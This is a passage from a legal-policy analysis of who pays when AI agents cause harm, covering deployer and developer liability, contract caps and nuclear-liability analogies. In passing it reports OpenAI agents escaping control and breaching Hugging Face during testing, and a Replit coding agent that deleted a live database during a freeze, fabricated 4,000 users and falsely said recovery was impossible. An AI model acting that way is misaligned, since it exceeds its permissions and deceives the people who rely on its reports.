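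Schnurr explains that the AI Act doesn't cover research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. If a liability statute copied that exemption, OpenAI could argue that it was not a deployer because it intended its test to stay inside a closed environment, even though its agents had attacked another company. The statute should therefore define "deployer" to include a developer that uses its own agents internally.

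California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

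The state claims unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants court orders, penalties of $2,500 for each violation, restitution of improperly obtained money or property, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. These remedies may change how OpenAI behaves, but they are not damages for Hugging Face's losses. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI in July for the agents' complete records and $100 million worth of computing power. Neither demand was a lawsuit, and OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

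### The case for starting with the deployer, and its weak points

A victim can usually find the deployer more easily than the suppliers. The shop, for example, could identify the broker from the database's records. Hugging Face had a harder time. It disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous agent system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), but it did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An agent that breaks in with stolen credentials does not identify its deployer, so this argument is weakest for some of the most serious accidents. But the developer would be just as hard to find, so the difficulty is a better argument for Srinivasan's logs and identities than for starting with someone else.

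The deployer also controls how its business uses the agent. But it can't retrain the model, and it may not control which model it has. In one of Schnurr's examples, a vendor replaces the model inside a customer's system with a newer version that performs very differently. In another, a hospital's early-warning system gets worse because a different vendor has updated the system that supplies its risk scores. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, although companies that host and deploy the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. The deployer's control is therefore a reason to make it pay something, but a weak reason to leave it with the full cost of the harm.

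Bertolini's maxim about benefits and burdens has a similar weakness. The developer earns fees from all one thousand businesses running its model, so under the same maxim the developer would have to pay too.

The comparison with an employer is perhaps the most intuitive argument. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, explain that an American employer takes on the employee's entire share of fault, even where other defendants pay only their own shares. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. Nguyen and colleagues share the Expert Group's worry about firms that replace staff with software, but don't commit to applying the employer rule to AI agents.

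The analogy faces the legal obstacle that the UK Taskforce identified, and it also overstates the deployer's influence. An employer chooses, trains and supervises its own workers, but the developer trained the broker's agent and supplies much the same agent to many businesses at once. A worker from a staffing agency is a closer comparison. If the agency had trained the worker badly, the client firm might reasonably pay the victim and then ask the agency to contribute. On that view, the analogy supports making the deployer pay first only if the deployer also has real recourse against the developer.

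### How far present law goes

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal refused to let a deployer blame its software. A passenger had relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot, and, as Blycha and colleagues note, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But the passenger was a customer, and he won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The case therefore doesn't establish that the shop could recover from a careful broker with whom it had no dealings.

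California's AB 316 made a similar principle law from January 1, 2026, by ruling out an AI system's autonomy as a defense. When three companies' systems interact, the natural reading is that all three lose the defense, though Srinivasan complains that the statute doesn't specify which of them does. But the statute doesn't rank the companies, and the shop would still have to prove its case against one of them. The broker could still argue that it had been careful.

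In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the supplier of screening software rather than the employers who deployed it. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the applicant proceed with a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the traditional legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The ruling did not find that Workday had discriminated. Colorado has since passed a law that divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

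The Workday case is a strong argument against exclusive channeling, which would allow claims only against deployers. If the same software rejected an applicant at fifty companies, the applicant would have to bring fifty lawsuits, each over one lost chance of a job. The vendor is the only company involved in all fifty rejections, so the applicant should be able to sue it directly, even if most victims would rather start with the deployer.

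### Strict liability or fault

Under present law, the deployer's liability mostly depends on fault, and courts seem unlikely to change this on their own. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. The same reasoning would protect deployers. Calo also thinks negligence law can push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

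Negligence may be easier to prove than the complexity of the models suggests. Lior compares the problem to a driverless car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the circumstances without examining the car's data. A court might similarly infer that something was wrong with an agent that wiped a block of storage despite instructions to ask first. But the inference doesn't show whose fault it was. The broker may have set up the agent as a sensible firm would. Under a channeling rule based on fault, the shop would then have to bring a new claim against the developer, which channeling was supposed to spare it.

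Strict liability also affects whether a business uses an agent at all. Suppose the broker has installed its approval step, and the agent is still expected to cause others $5,000 a year in losses. After paying for the step, the broker saves $4,000 a year compared with employing a clerk, who would cause none of these losses. Under negligence, the careful broker pays no damages and keeps the agent, even though the agent costs other people more than it saves the broker. Under strict liability, the broker would have to pay for those losses, so it would go back to the clerk.

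Blycha and colleagues worry that strict liability would discourage businesses from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They are promoting a system for registering and controlling agents, so they have a reason to emphasize what businesses lack, but an insurer would struggle to price a policy for an agent without reliable logs. A legislature could start by applying strict liability to harms that are easy to recognize and value, such as injuries, stolen money and destroyed records, and cap the amounts if necessary. Strict liability would be a poor fit for decisions like rejecting a job applicant, for the reason Wendehorst gave, and discrimination law already applies the right test to them.

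### Whom jurors blame when the machine can't pay

If liability depends on fault and several parties share it, someone has to decide what percentage each party bears, and in the United States that is often a jury. Nguyen and colleagues tested what jurors do when they think the AI itself is to blame. They recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and had each of them judge two of four fictional accidents, which produced 398 records. Each accident cost the victim $100,000.

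Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned some of the legal rules for converting fault into damages and could revise their answers while a calculator showed what each party would owe.

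In the first round, 69 of the 190 participants (36%) who passed the attention checks on both accidents blamed the AI for at least one of them. Across all 389 valid records, the AI received some blame in 97. When the AI was no longer an option, participants reassigned its share in different ways. For example, three participants had each assigned 10% of the fault for a leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then added the AI's entire 15% to the company's share. Another increased the remaining shares proportionally, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third changed the shares to 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user.

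If each defendant owes only its own share, the company owes the victim $55,000 and the user owes $35,000 under the first participant's answer. Under the last participant's answer, the company owes $30,000 and the user owes $45,000. If the user has no money, the victim therefore collects $30,000 from the company under the last answer, instead of $55,000 under the first.

Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. Compared with a rule that the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 records (73%). Compared with a rule that divides the AI's fault among the other parties in proportion to their own shares, it leaked in 26 of 95 records (27%). The first figure suits readers who accept the employer analogy, because it counts every departure from what an employer would owe. The second is better evidence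 that jurors actively shift blame to the victim or the user. Both figures leave out participants who never blamed the AI. As shares of all valid records, they are about 18% and 7%.

Some of this movement may be noise, since the experiment had no group that answered the same question twice. Real jurors also hear evidence and deliberate together. Still, the results suggest that a victim can lose money because jurors blame something that cannot pay.

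The researchers propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would protect the victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay. There was little sign that jurors would abuse the rule by inventing fault to make a rich company pay. After learning of a rule with a sharp cut-off, participants crossed the cut-off in only 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. But joint and several liability does not help when blame shifts only to the victim, which happened in 23 of the 97 records.

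Strict liability for a single payer has the same limit. The shop could collect from the broker before anyone divided the fault among the firms, but a jury could still reduce the shop's damages if it found the shop partly to blame. A statute could prevent most such reductions by counting only extreme recklessness against the victim, as Bertolini was willing to consider.

One of the four accidents closely resembles the shop's. A restaurant owner and an electronics seller share a server. The restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and it frees up space by deleting old order data without asking. Most of that data belongs to the seller, who has ignored two emails recommending backups. Once participants could no longer blame the AI, they put an average of 41% of the fault on the seller.

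Nguyen and colleagues call the AI company the "deployer" because it both developed and deployed the system. They expect separate developers and deployers to settle their shares by contract. But the restaurant owner, whom they call the "user", runs the agent for his own business, so he is the deployer under the AI Act. Any blame that shifts from the company to him therefore shifts from a developer to a deployer, and we can't use the experiment to predict how a jury would divide the shop's loss between the broker and the developer. Under a strict channeling rule, the restaurant owner would have to pay the seller first, whatever the jurors thought of the machine, and then try to recover some of the money from the company that made it.

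## How a deployer recovers from suppliers, and what stops it

Suppose a channeling statute has made the freight broker pay the shop its $1 million, and the broker wants some of the money back. The broker has to find out what went wrong, choose a supplier to pursue, find a legal ground for the claim, get past the limits in its contracts and then collect. A claim can fail at any of these steps. Under the standard terms of the largest model developers, a small deployer would recover almost nothing even if it won.

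### Finding the cause

The broker knows that its agent sent the deletion command. It now has to show why, and several firms hold the relevant evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence that points to it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The broker's instructions or permissions | The prompt asked for too much, or the agent had access it didn't need | Broker |
| The fine-tuning | The tuned model gets around access errors more often than the original model on the same task | Fine-tuner (tuned model and training data) and developer (original model) |
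| The foundation model | The original model does the same thing about as often, despite clear instructions | Developer |
| The tool | The database erased more than the command covered | Tool provider |

A faulty tool is the easiest of these to check for, because an expert can compare the agent's command with what the database did. In the broker's case, the two match. The broker could still argue that a well-designed tool would have asked for confirmation before erasing a whole block of storage.

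Separating the model's contribution from the fine-tuning's is much harder. An expert could rebuild the night's task in a copy of the database and run it thousands of times. If the original model wiped the block in one run out of 1,000 and the tuned model did so in four, the tuning would account for about three-quarters of the risk, and a court could use that to divide the blame. But 5,000 runs of the original model would produce only about five deletions, so the estimate would be rough. The expert would also need the exact versions of both models used that night, and the developer may have replaced its version since.

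Suppliers can also delete records that a deployer needs as evidence. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement commits the company to deleting a customer's content within thirty days after the contract ends, unless the law requires it to keep the data or the customer has agreed otherwise. A broker that cancels its contract could therefore lose the developer's copy of the evidence. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) allow the company to log paying customers' prompts and responses for "a limited period of time" to detect misuse and make legally required disclosures. Neither company has promised to store records for a customer's future lawsuit, so the broker needs to keep its own.

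The deployer should also keep its records where the agent can't edit them. In July 2025, during a freeze on changes, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin of SaaStr. According to the newsletter secureagentics, the agent then filled a table with 4,000 fake users and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. An investigator who relied on that database or the agent's account would have started with false evidence.

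*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine how the agent pursued goals, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as stand-ins for intent, foresight and reasonable care. Courts would then draw a graph connecting the agent's behavior to the developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users who shaped it. The evidence about safeguards is probably the most useful to the broker, because everyone agrees that no one wanted the deletion and the dispute is mainly about which firm could have added a check before it. The graph would help a court see which firm that was, but only if the firms had kept the records needed to draw it.

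### Choosing a supplier and a legal ground

The developer is the supplier most likely to have the money to pay a claim. The fine-tuner may be easier to hold responsible, but it could be a small company with few assets. The tool provider is worth pursuing only if its tool malfunctioned or lacked a safeguard that a careful provider would have included.

A contract claim is the simplest if the supplier broke a promise. But Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide its models "as is" and disclaim any promise that they are free of errors. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, so to sue OpenAI for breach, the broker would have to find a statement in the documentation that turned out to be wrong. The broker would have a better claim against a fine-tuner whose contract promised that the freight agent would always ask before deleting anything.

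Contribution is harder, because the broker normally has to show that the supplier was also liable to the shop. A statute that makes the broker pay without fault doesn't make the developer liable, so the broker faces most of the obstacles the shop would have faced in suing the developer. But the broker has better evidence than the shop and probably more money for experts.

The broker could instead claim that the developer's negligence harmed the broker itself. But that loss is purely financial, and the usual rule against negligence claims for such losses is especially hard to avoid when the two firms could have dealt with the risk in their contract.

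The broker could also claim that the model was a defective product. American law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where a product departs from its maker's design, from a design defect, where the design itself is unsafe. The maker is liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was. To prove a design defect, the claimant usually has to show that a safer design was feasible, which would be hard for a freight broker to show about a large language model.

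Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The broker could then point to gaps in what the model had learned about access errors, without having to propose a better model. This would help, but the broker would still need to see the training data and explain what adequate data would have looked like, so the parties would still argue to some extent about reasonable care.

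Herbosch is fairly optimistic about proving causation. He compares AI with medical malpractice, where experts often can't be sure that proper treatment would have saved the patient. Some courts in such cases compensate the patient for the lost chance. If better training would have had a 40% chance of preventing the deletion, a court that did the same could award the broker 40% of its loss. The broker would get nothing if the court required it to show that better training would more likely than not have prevented the deletion.

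### What developers' contracts allow

Even if a deployer's claim succeeds, its contract with the supplier can limit what it recovers. The table compares the terms for business customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud, which is one of the ways businesses buy Google's Gemini models.

| Developer | Cap on damages | What the developer indemnifies | What the customer indemnifies |
|---|---|---|---|
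| Anthropic | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Intellectual property claims | Claims related to the customer's inputs or data, or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules |
| OpenAI | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event | Intellectual property claims | Claims related to the customer's applications or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |
| Google Cloud | Fees paid in 12 months | Intellectual property claims, with extra cover for listed AI services | Claims over the customer's data or applications |

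The OpenAI indemnities in the table come from the May 2025 version of OpenAI's terms. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found that a later version, dated January 1, 2026, kept the 12-month cap. ConductAtlas is also the source for Google Cloud's cap and customer indemnity. The list of AI services with extra cover comes from Google.

If the broker paid Anthropic $20,000 over the past year, it can recover at most $20,000 of its $1 million. Anthropic's cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, so the broker can't avoid it by suing on different legal grounds. Anthropic also excludes indirect losses, and specifically mentions lost data. The two sides could argue at length over whether the broker's payment to the shop is an indirect loss, and if it is, the broker would recover nothing.

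The developers' own indemnities don't help a deployer whose agent destroys someone's records. They protect customers against other claims, such as a publisher's complaint that a model's output copied its book.

The customer's indemnity is more dangerous because the cap doesn't apply to it. Suppose the shop sued OpenAI instead of the broker and won $400,000. OpenAI could demand the money from whichever customer had built the freight agent, since the agent is an application running on its model. OpenAI might not succeed, because courts are often reluctant to make one firm pay for another's negligence unless the contract is explicit. But the clause still weakens one of the main arguments for non-exclusive channeling, because letting victims sue the developer does little to improve the developer's incentives if it can recover the damages from its customers.

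Anthropic's version is narrower. Its terms refer to the customer's inputs and data and to use that violates certain rules, although secureagentics describes it as covering claims that arise from a customer's use of the model's outputs. Still, the broker's instruction to clear the expired bookings was an input, and Anthropic could argue that the shop's claim was "related to" that input.

Developers have also added clauses about agents. Google makes Gemini API customers "solely responsible" for what its agentic services do, and forbids them from automatically bypassing requests for human confirmation. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make customers responsible for the actions of its agentic features and for supervising them. A developer could cite such a clause to argue that the customer accepted the whole risk, and that the developer therefore owes nothing, even below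 the cap.

Some buyers don't realize this. One chief executive, described in secureagentics, assumed his company could pursue the model provider if the model went rogue. This is one anecdote, but few small businesses are likely to have a lawyer read the terms before connecting an agent to a database.

Suppliers of tools use similar contracts. The software company Linear (2026) announced terms that require it to defend customers against intellectual property claims and that apply the same liability caps to both sides. A mutual cap does little for a customer that is unlikely to cause its supplier a large loss.

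If the broker instead buys the finished agent from the fine-tuner and never deals with the developer, it hasn't agreed to the developer's cap and may be able to seek the full $400,000 from the developer in contribution. But the fine-tuner has signed the developer's terms, so the developer could demand the money from the fine-tuner under the customer indemnity. The fine-tuner could then bear the loss, and it may be the firm least able to pay.

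Large buyers can get different terms. OpenAI's agreement for US federal agencies, approved in April 2026, doesn't require the customer to indemnify OpenAI, and it lifts the liability cap for fraud and for deaths or injuries caused by OpenAI's negligence. This is weak evidence of what a large private company could negotiate, because federal agencies generally can't legally promise open-ended indemnities. The 12-month cap in the federal agreement still applies to most financial losses, including one like the broker's.

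### Getting past the cap

OpenAI's liability cap has an exception for willful misconduct and gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from ordinary care. The 2026 version keeps this exception, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026). Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but their cap applies only as far as the law permits, and California courts won't enforce a limit on liability for deliberate wrongs.

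Whether a liability cap covers a contribution claim may also depend on its wording. OpenAI limits its liability "under the Agreement", while Anthropic limits damages "arising out of or related to" its terms. A broker that had signed with OpenAI could argue that its contribution claim is based on OpenAI's wrong to the shop and so falls outside the agreement. That argument would be much harder to make against Anthropic.

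Delta Air Lines has tried to recover losses from a software vendor by claiming gross negligence. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and Delta canceled about 7,000 flights. The airline estimated its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer said the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions, which would be less than 2% of that amount. Delta sued in Georgia, and in May 2025 a judge let it proceed with claims that included gross negligence, without deciding whether CrowdStrike owed anything.

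Delta had two advantages that the broker lacks. Nobody disputed that CrowdStrike's update had caused the crashes, so Delta didn't have to establish the cause, which is the hardest part of the broker's investigation. It also had enough at stake to justify paying for years of litigation. But Delta was mainly claiming for its own losses. A court might be more willing to relax a liability cap for a firm that had compensated an innocent outsider, though the usual contract wording doesn't distinguish between the two.

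Anthropic requires a broker with a claim to negotiate informally for 45 days and then go before a single arbitrator in San Francisco, or in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Arbitration is usually private, so even if the broker proves a fault in the model, later deployers may have no record of it to use.

### The effective recourse share

These obstacles multiply. Suppose that a deployer can trace the cause to the developer in 60% of cases, that its legal ground succeeds in half of those, and that it can then recover half of its loss under the cap. These figures are illustrative, not estimates from data. The effective recourse share is

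0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The deployer can expect to recover 15% of its losses, or $150,000 of the $1 million, before legal costs. The figure for each step applies only to cases that got past the previous one, so the 50% chance of success is for cases where the deployer has traced the cause.

The calculation assumes the developer is entirely to blame whenever the claim succeeds. If the court assigned the developer only 40% of the blame, the deployer would recover $400,000 from a successful claim and the share would fall to 12%, as in the earlier example.

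The last 0.5 is generous. With a cap of one year's fees, a deployer can recover half of a $1 million loss only if it pays the developer $500,000 a year. The broker pays $20,000, so it can recover only 2% of its loss, and its effective recourse share is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.006.

That is $6,000, but legal costs make the claim pointless. Even after tracing the cause, the broker has a 50% chance of winning $20,000, so the claim is worth $10,000. Experts and arbitration would cost $100,000, so the broker would not pursue it and its share is effectively zero. A large deployer with the same costs would still go ahead, because its claim would be worth $250,000 at that stage.

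The same cap would bind the broker's insurer.

### The case for leaving it to contract

There is still a reasonable argument for enforcing these terms. The broker and the developer are both businesses, and the shop has already received its money. If the broker prefers a cheaper model to a right to sue, it isn't obvious why a legislature should forbid that choice.

Recourse would also raise prices. If the developer bore 40% of the thousand businesses' $10 million in yearly losses, it would have to charge each of them an average of $4,000 more a year. It can't easily see which businesses require approval for deletions, so a careful broker might pay the same surcharge as a careless one. With a cap on recourse, each business pays for the losses its own practices cause. Developers might also refuse to serve customers in risky industries if a $20,000 contract could produce a $1 million bill.

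In principle, contracts could give the developer a reason to make its model safer. A change that halved the risk would save each deployer $5,000 a year, so deployers should be willing to pay up to $5,000 more a year for the safer model. But they would have to know which model is safer, and a business with a 1% yearly chance of an accident learns almost nothing about that from its own experience. A developer's assurances are also hard to check. Good public measurements of agent accidents would make the case for enforcing the caps much stronger.

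The argument is also weaker for a standard form than for a negotiated contract. A company spending millions on AI can ask for a higher cap, while the broker can only accept the terms or go to another developer with a very similar cap.

### Colorado's division of fault

Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaces the state's earlier AI Act and takes effect in January 2027, covers automated technology that materially influences consequential decisions about people. When someone brings a claim over such a decision under the state's anti-discrimination law, the statute divides responsibility among developers and deployers according to their relative fault, as Nguyen and colleagues explain.

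Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $100,000, and the court assigns 70% of the fault to the developer of the screening software and 30% to the employer. The developer's share is $70,000 and the employer's is $30,000. The employer doesn't need to show that the developer broke a contract, so it has a firmer basis for sharing the loss than most deployers have. But the court still has to work out the percentages, which raises problems of evidence. The rule also wouldn't help the broker, because deleting a shop's records isn't discrimination.

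An employer that had made an enforceable promise to indemnify the developer could still have to pay the developer's $70,000. If a legislature wants a division of fault to determine who finally pays, it therefore also has to restrict indemnity clauses.

### Repairing recourse

Legislators could improve the deployer's evidence or remove the cap. The table shows how these two reforms would change the effective recourse share if better evidence let deployers trace the cause in 90% of cases instead of 60%. It again leaves out legal costs and assumes the developer is wholly to blame when a claim succeeds.

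| Rule | Deployer paying $20,000 a year | Deployer paying $500,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contract | 0.6% | 15% |
| Better evidence | 0.9% | 22.5% |
| No cap | 30% | 30% |
| Better evidence and no cap | 45% | 45% |

Better evidence barely helps a small deployer while the contract caps the developer's liability. The most important reform is therefore a right of recourse that a contract can't take away. This right could cover only money the deployer has paid to third parties, so developers could still cap their liability for a customer's own downtime and lost profits. The statute would also have to stop developers from using the customer's indemnity to recover what they pay under this right.

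A complete ban on caps would be hard on small suppliers and might drive some out of the market. A reasonable compromise would be to set a minimum cap on recourse, such as $200,000 per accident. The broker's share would then rise from 0.6% to 6%, and once the broker had traced the cause, a claim with a 50% chance of success would be worth $100,000, which might just cover the cost of bringing it. Legislators could let large deployers negotiate a lower cap, since those deployers have lawyers and can ask for something in return.

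To provide better evidence, the deployer should have a duty to keep its instructions, permission settings and a record of every command. The developer should have a duty to preserve the model version involved in a reported accident, or at least give an independent expert access to it, and to disclose similar failures it already knew about. Sharing these records would expose trade secrets and customers' data, so a court or arbitrator would need to control who saw them.

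Deployers might keep better logs if the logs were useful to them before an accident. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, suggest that online platforms should have to admit a user's agent if it meets certified standards, one of which is that others can audit its actions. They are concerned with access to platforms, not liability, but a freight broker that needed auditable logs to get its agent into customers' systems would already have most of the records for a recourse claim.

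A presumption about cause would help where the evidence remains unclear. If the logs showed that the agent had disobeyed a clear instruction, and the broker had set sensible permissions, courts could presume that the model caused the harm unless the developer proved otherwise. The developer is better placed than the broker to test the model. But this presumption can make the developer pay for the fine-tuner's mistakes, which would give fine-tuners less reason to be careful. The developer should therefore be able to rebut it by showing that the model rarely behaved this way before fine-tuning. The broker should lose the presumption if it failed to keep complete logs, because otherwise it could gain by deleting a prompt that hurt its case.

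Pooling claims would spread the cost of the investigation. If an expert charges $200,000 to test a model, most single claims can't justify the expense, but ten deployers with the same problem would pay only $20,000 each. Contracts can restrict pooling too. Anthropic's customers waive the right to take part in class actions. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which the company has since replaced, also prohibited class actions, but grouped similar claims into batches of up to 50 when at least 25 customers with the same or similar lawyers filed them within 90 days. Each batch had one arbitrator and one hearing, which suggests that a developer can accept some pooling.

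But ten brokers with caps of $20,000 each could together recover at most $200,000, however strong their evidence, and the expert's bill alone would use up all of it.

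## Nuclear power: exclusive operator liability with little recourse

Model developers' standard terms limit the freight broker's recourse claim to $20,000. Nuclear law deliberately puts the operator of a power station in a similar position. The operator alone must compensate everyone harmed by an accident, and it usually cannot recover the money from the firms that designed, built and supplied the plant. Governments settled on this arrangement around 1960 and explained why, so we can check whether their reasons apply to AI agents.

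### The Paris Convention

The Paris Convention is a 1960 treaty on nuclear accidents whose parties include France, Germany, the UK and Türkiye. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) defines a plant's operator as whoever the public authority has designated or recognized as such. This is normally the license holder, and courts have to accept the designation. Victims of a nuclear accident therefore don't have to argue about who the operator is, whereas the victim of an AI agent might have to argue about who deployed it.

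Suppose a defective valve lets radioactive material escape from a nuclear plant and contaminate a farm. The farmer has to prove that the accident caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The farmer can sue only the operator or, where national law allows it, the operator's insurer. The farmer can't sue the valve's manufacturer, even with proof that the valve was defective.

The operator has very few defenses. Armed conflict, civil war or insurrection excuses it, but an earthquake or a terrorist attack does not. National law may also let a court reduce the compensation of a victim who was grossly negligent or meant to cause harm. According to the treaty's official commentary, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the rule is this strict because operators can take precautions and potential victims can't protect themselves.

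Each country must make its operators liable for at least €700 million per accident, or at least €70 million for low-risk installations such as small research reactors. Some countries set no upper limit. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security, which nobody can cancel without giving the authorities at least two months' notice. If the security is missing or too small, the state must make up the difference to €700 million. Victims have thirty years to claim for injury or death and ten years for other losses.

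Article 6(f) gives the operator recourse in only two situations. The operator can recover from an individual who intended to cause nuclear damage, but not from that individual's employer, and from a supplier whose contract expressly allows it. If the valve's manufacturer was careless but its contract doesn't mention recourse, the operator bears the whole loss.

### Why the drafters protected suppliers

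The Nuclear Energy Agency's commentary gives two main reasons for channeling. Channeling avoids long disputes about who is legally liable, and it lets insurers concentrate their limited capacity on the operator. Otherwise, every firm that had supplied the plant would need its own insurance, which would be hard to get.

The first reason does little to justify barring recourse, because the farmer already has the money by the time the operator sues the valve's manufacturer. The case for barring recourse therefore depends mostly on insurance. If an operator and four suppliers each had to insure against the same €700 million liability, insurers would commit €3.5 billion to protect victims who could never collect more than €700 million. The commentary calls this a costly duplication with "no additional benefit to victims". Bertolini makes the same objection to holding every AI operator liable,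 but the objection is much stronger for nuclear power, because few insurers will cover a loss of this size, whereas an insurer can easily cover a broker and its suppliers for $1 million each.

The drafters also wanted to help the industry grow. In the treaty's preamble, they promised adequate compensation without hindering the development of nuclear energy, and the commentary lists exempting builders and suppliers as one of the regime's three primary objectives. Their argument about duplication also does not account for prevention. Recourse could give the manufacturer a reason to make a better valve, even if it does nothing for a farmer whose land is already contaminated.

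### How the United States pays without shielding suppliers from suit

The United States reaches a similar result differently. Lawyers call the Paris arrangement *legal channeling* because the law removes everyone else's liability. The US uses *economic channeling* under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Suppliers may still be liable under ordinary law, but the operator's cover pays on their behalf. An American farmer could sue the valve's manufacturer and win, and the money would come from the operator's cover.

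That cover has two main layers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owners of each site buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the industry shares the excess equally across all large reactors, up to about $158 million each (Congressional Research Service, 2025). With 95 reactors in the pool, this second layer can raise about $15 billion. An accident that cost $2 billion would use up the site's insurance and leave $1.5 billion for the industry to cover, or about $16 million per reactor.

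If this isn't enough, operators can owe a further 5%, which brings the total to just over $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has to decide whether to provide more. The money could also arrive slowly, because the regulation in eCFR's *Title 10* limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million per accident in any calendar year. The full $158 million would take seven years to collect.

An industry that promises to pay after an accident might not have the money by then. US operators therefore have to show every year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit or proof of sufficient cash flow. If an operator fails to pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can pay on its behalf, take a lien on its property and eventually suspend its license.

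The largest claim on this system so far came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, reimbursed lost wages and later settled a class action. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the total at about $71 million, including litigation costs, well within the $140 million of private insurance then available. The early payments are good evidence that a designated insurer can get money to victims quickly, but the claims were too small to test the second layer of coverage, and channeling didn't prevent litigation that lasted until 2003.

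The American system shows that a country can concentrate insurance without taking away victims' claims against suppliers. A deployer's policy could similarly cover whatever the developer owes to victims. But this would not improve the developer's incentive to prevent harm. A valve manufacturer whose customer's insurance pays for its mistakes has no more reason to be careful than one with legal immunity.

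### India's experiment with wider recourse

India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 made operators pay victims without proof of fault, as the Paris Convention does, but it let operators recover from suppliers of defective equipment. That recourse resembles the statutory right that would let a deployer recover from a developer regardless of their contract.

The 2025 change went well beyond recourse. The table draws on *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill* (Toppo, 2025), which summarizes the new law as its sponsors introduced it. One crore is ten million, so 3,000 crore rupees is 30 billion rupees, or roughly $360 million.

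| | Earlier law | 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run a nuclear plant | Government entities | Government entities and private Indian companies |
| Limit on the operator's liability | 1,500 crore rupees for most reactors | 100 to 3,000 crore rupees, depending on the plant's capacity |
| Recourse where a contract provides it | Yes | Yes |
| Recourse for deliberate harm | Yes | Yes |
| Recourse for defective equipment | Yes | No |

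According to CSIS's *Back in Play*, a 2008 agreement between the United States and India had opened the way for nuclear trade, but foreign vendors considered the liability risk under the 2010 Act commercially unviable. In 2015 the two governments tried to solve the problem with an insurance pool, but it attracted little interest, largely because companies worried about the cost of the insurance and the liability that would remain.

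India gave up on this approach in December 2025 with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. The government wants to expand nuclear capacity from about 8 gigawatts to 100 gigawatts by 2047, and it needs private and foreign investment to do so.

India's experience is reasonable evidence that a right of recourse can drive suppliers away, though weaker than it first appears. The operator could recover only what it had paid, which the 2010 Act capped at 1,500 crore rupees (about $180 million), a small amount compared with the price of a large reactor. Vendors also worried about Section 46 of the Act, which preserved claims under other laws that victims might have used to sue a vendor directly for far more. So some of their reluctance may have been due to the lack of exclusive channeling rather than to recourse.

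Russia's state-owned nuclear company stayed in India and continued to build reactors at Kudankulam, in the south of the country. A state-backed firm may be more willing than a private one to accept a small risk of a very large liability.

Liability wasn't the only obstacle to nuclear projects in India. CSIS reports that India's electricity authority puts the cost of nuclear power at more than 6 rupees per kilowatt-hour, while recent auctions for solar power with storage produced prices of 3.1 to 3.5 rupees. Some projects might have failed under any liability law. Since the SHANTI Act also ended the state's monopoly, an increase in new projects wouldn't prove that recourse had been the problem.

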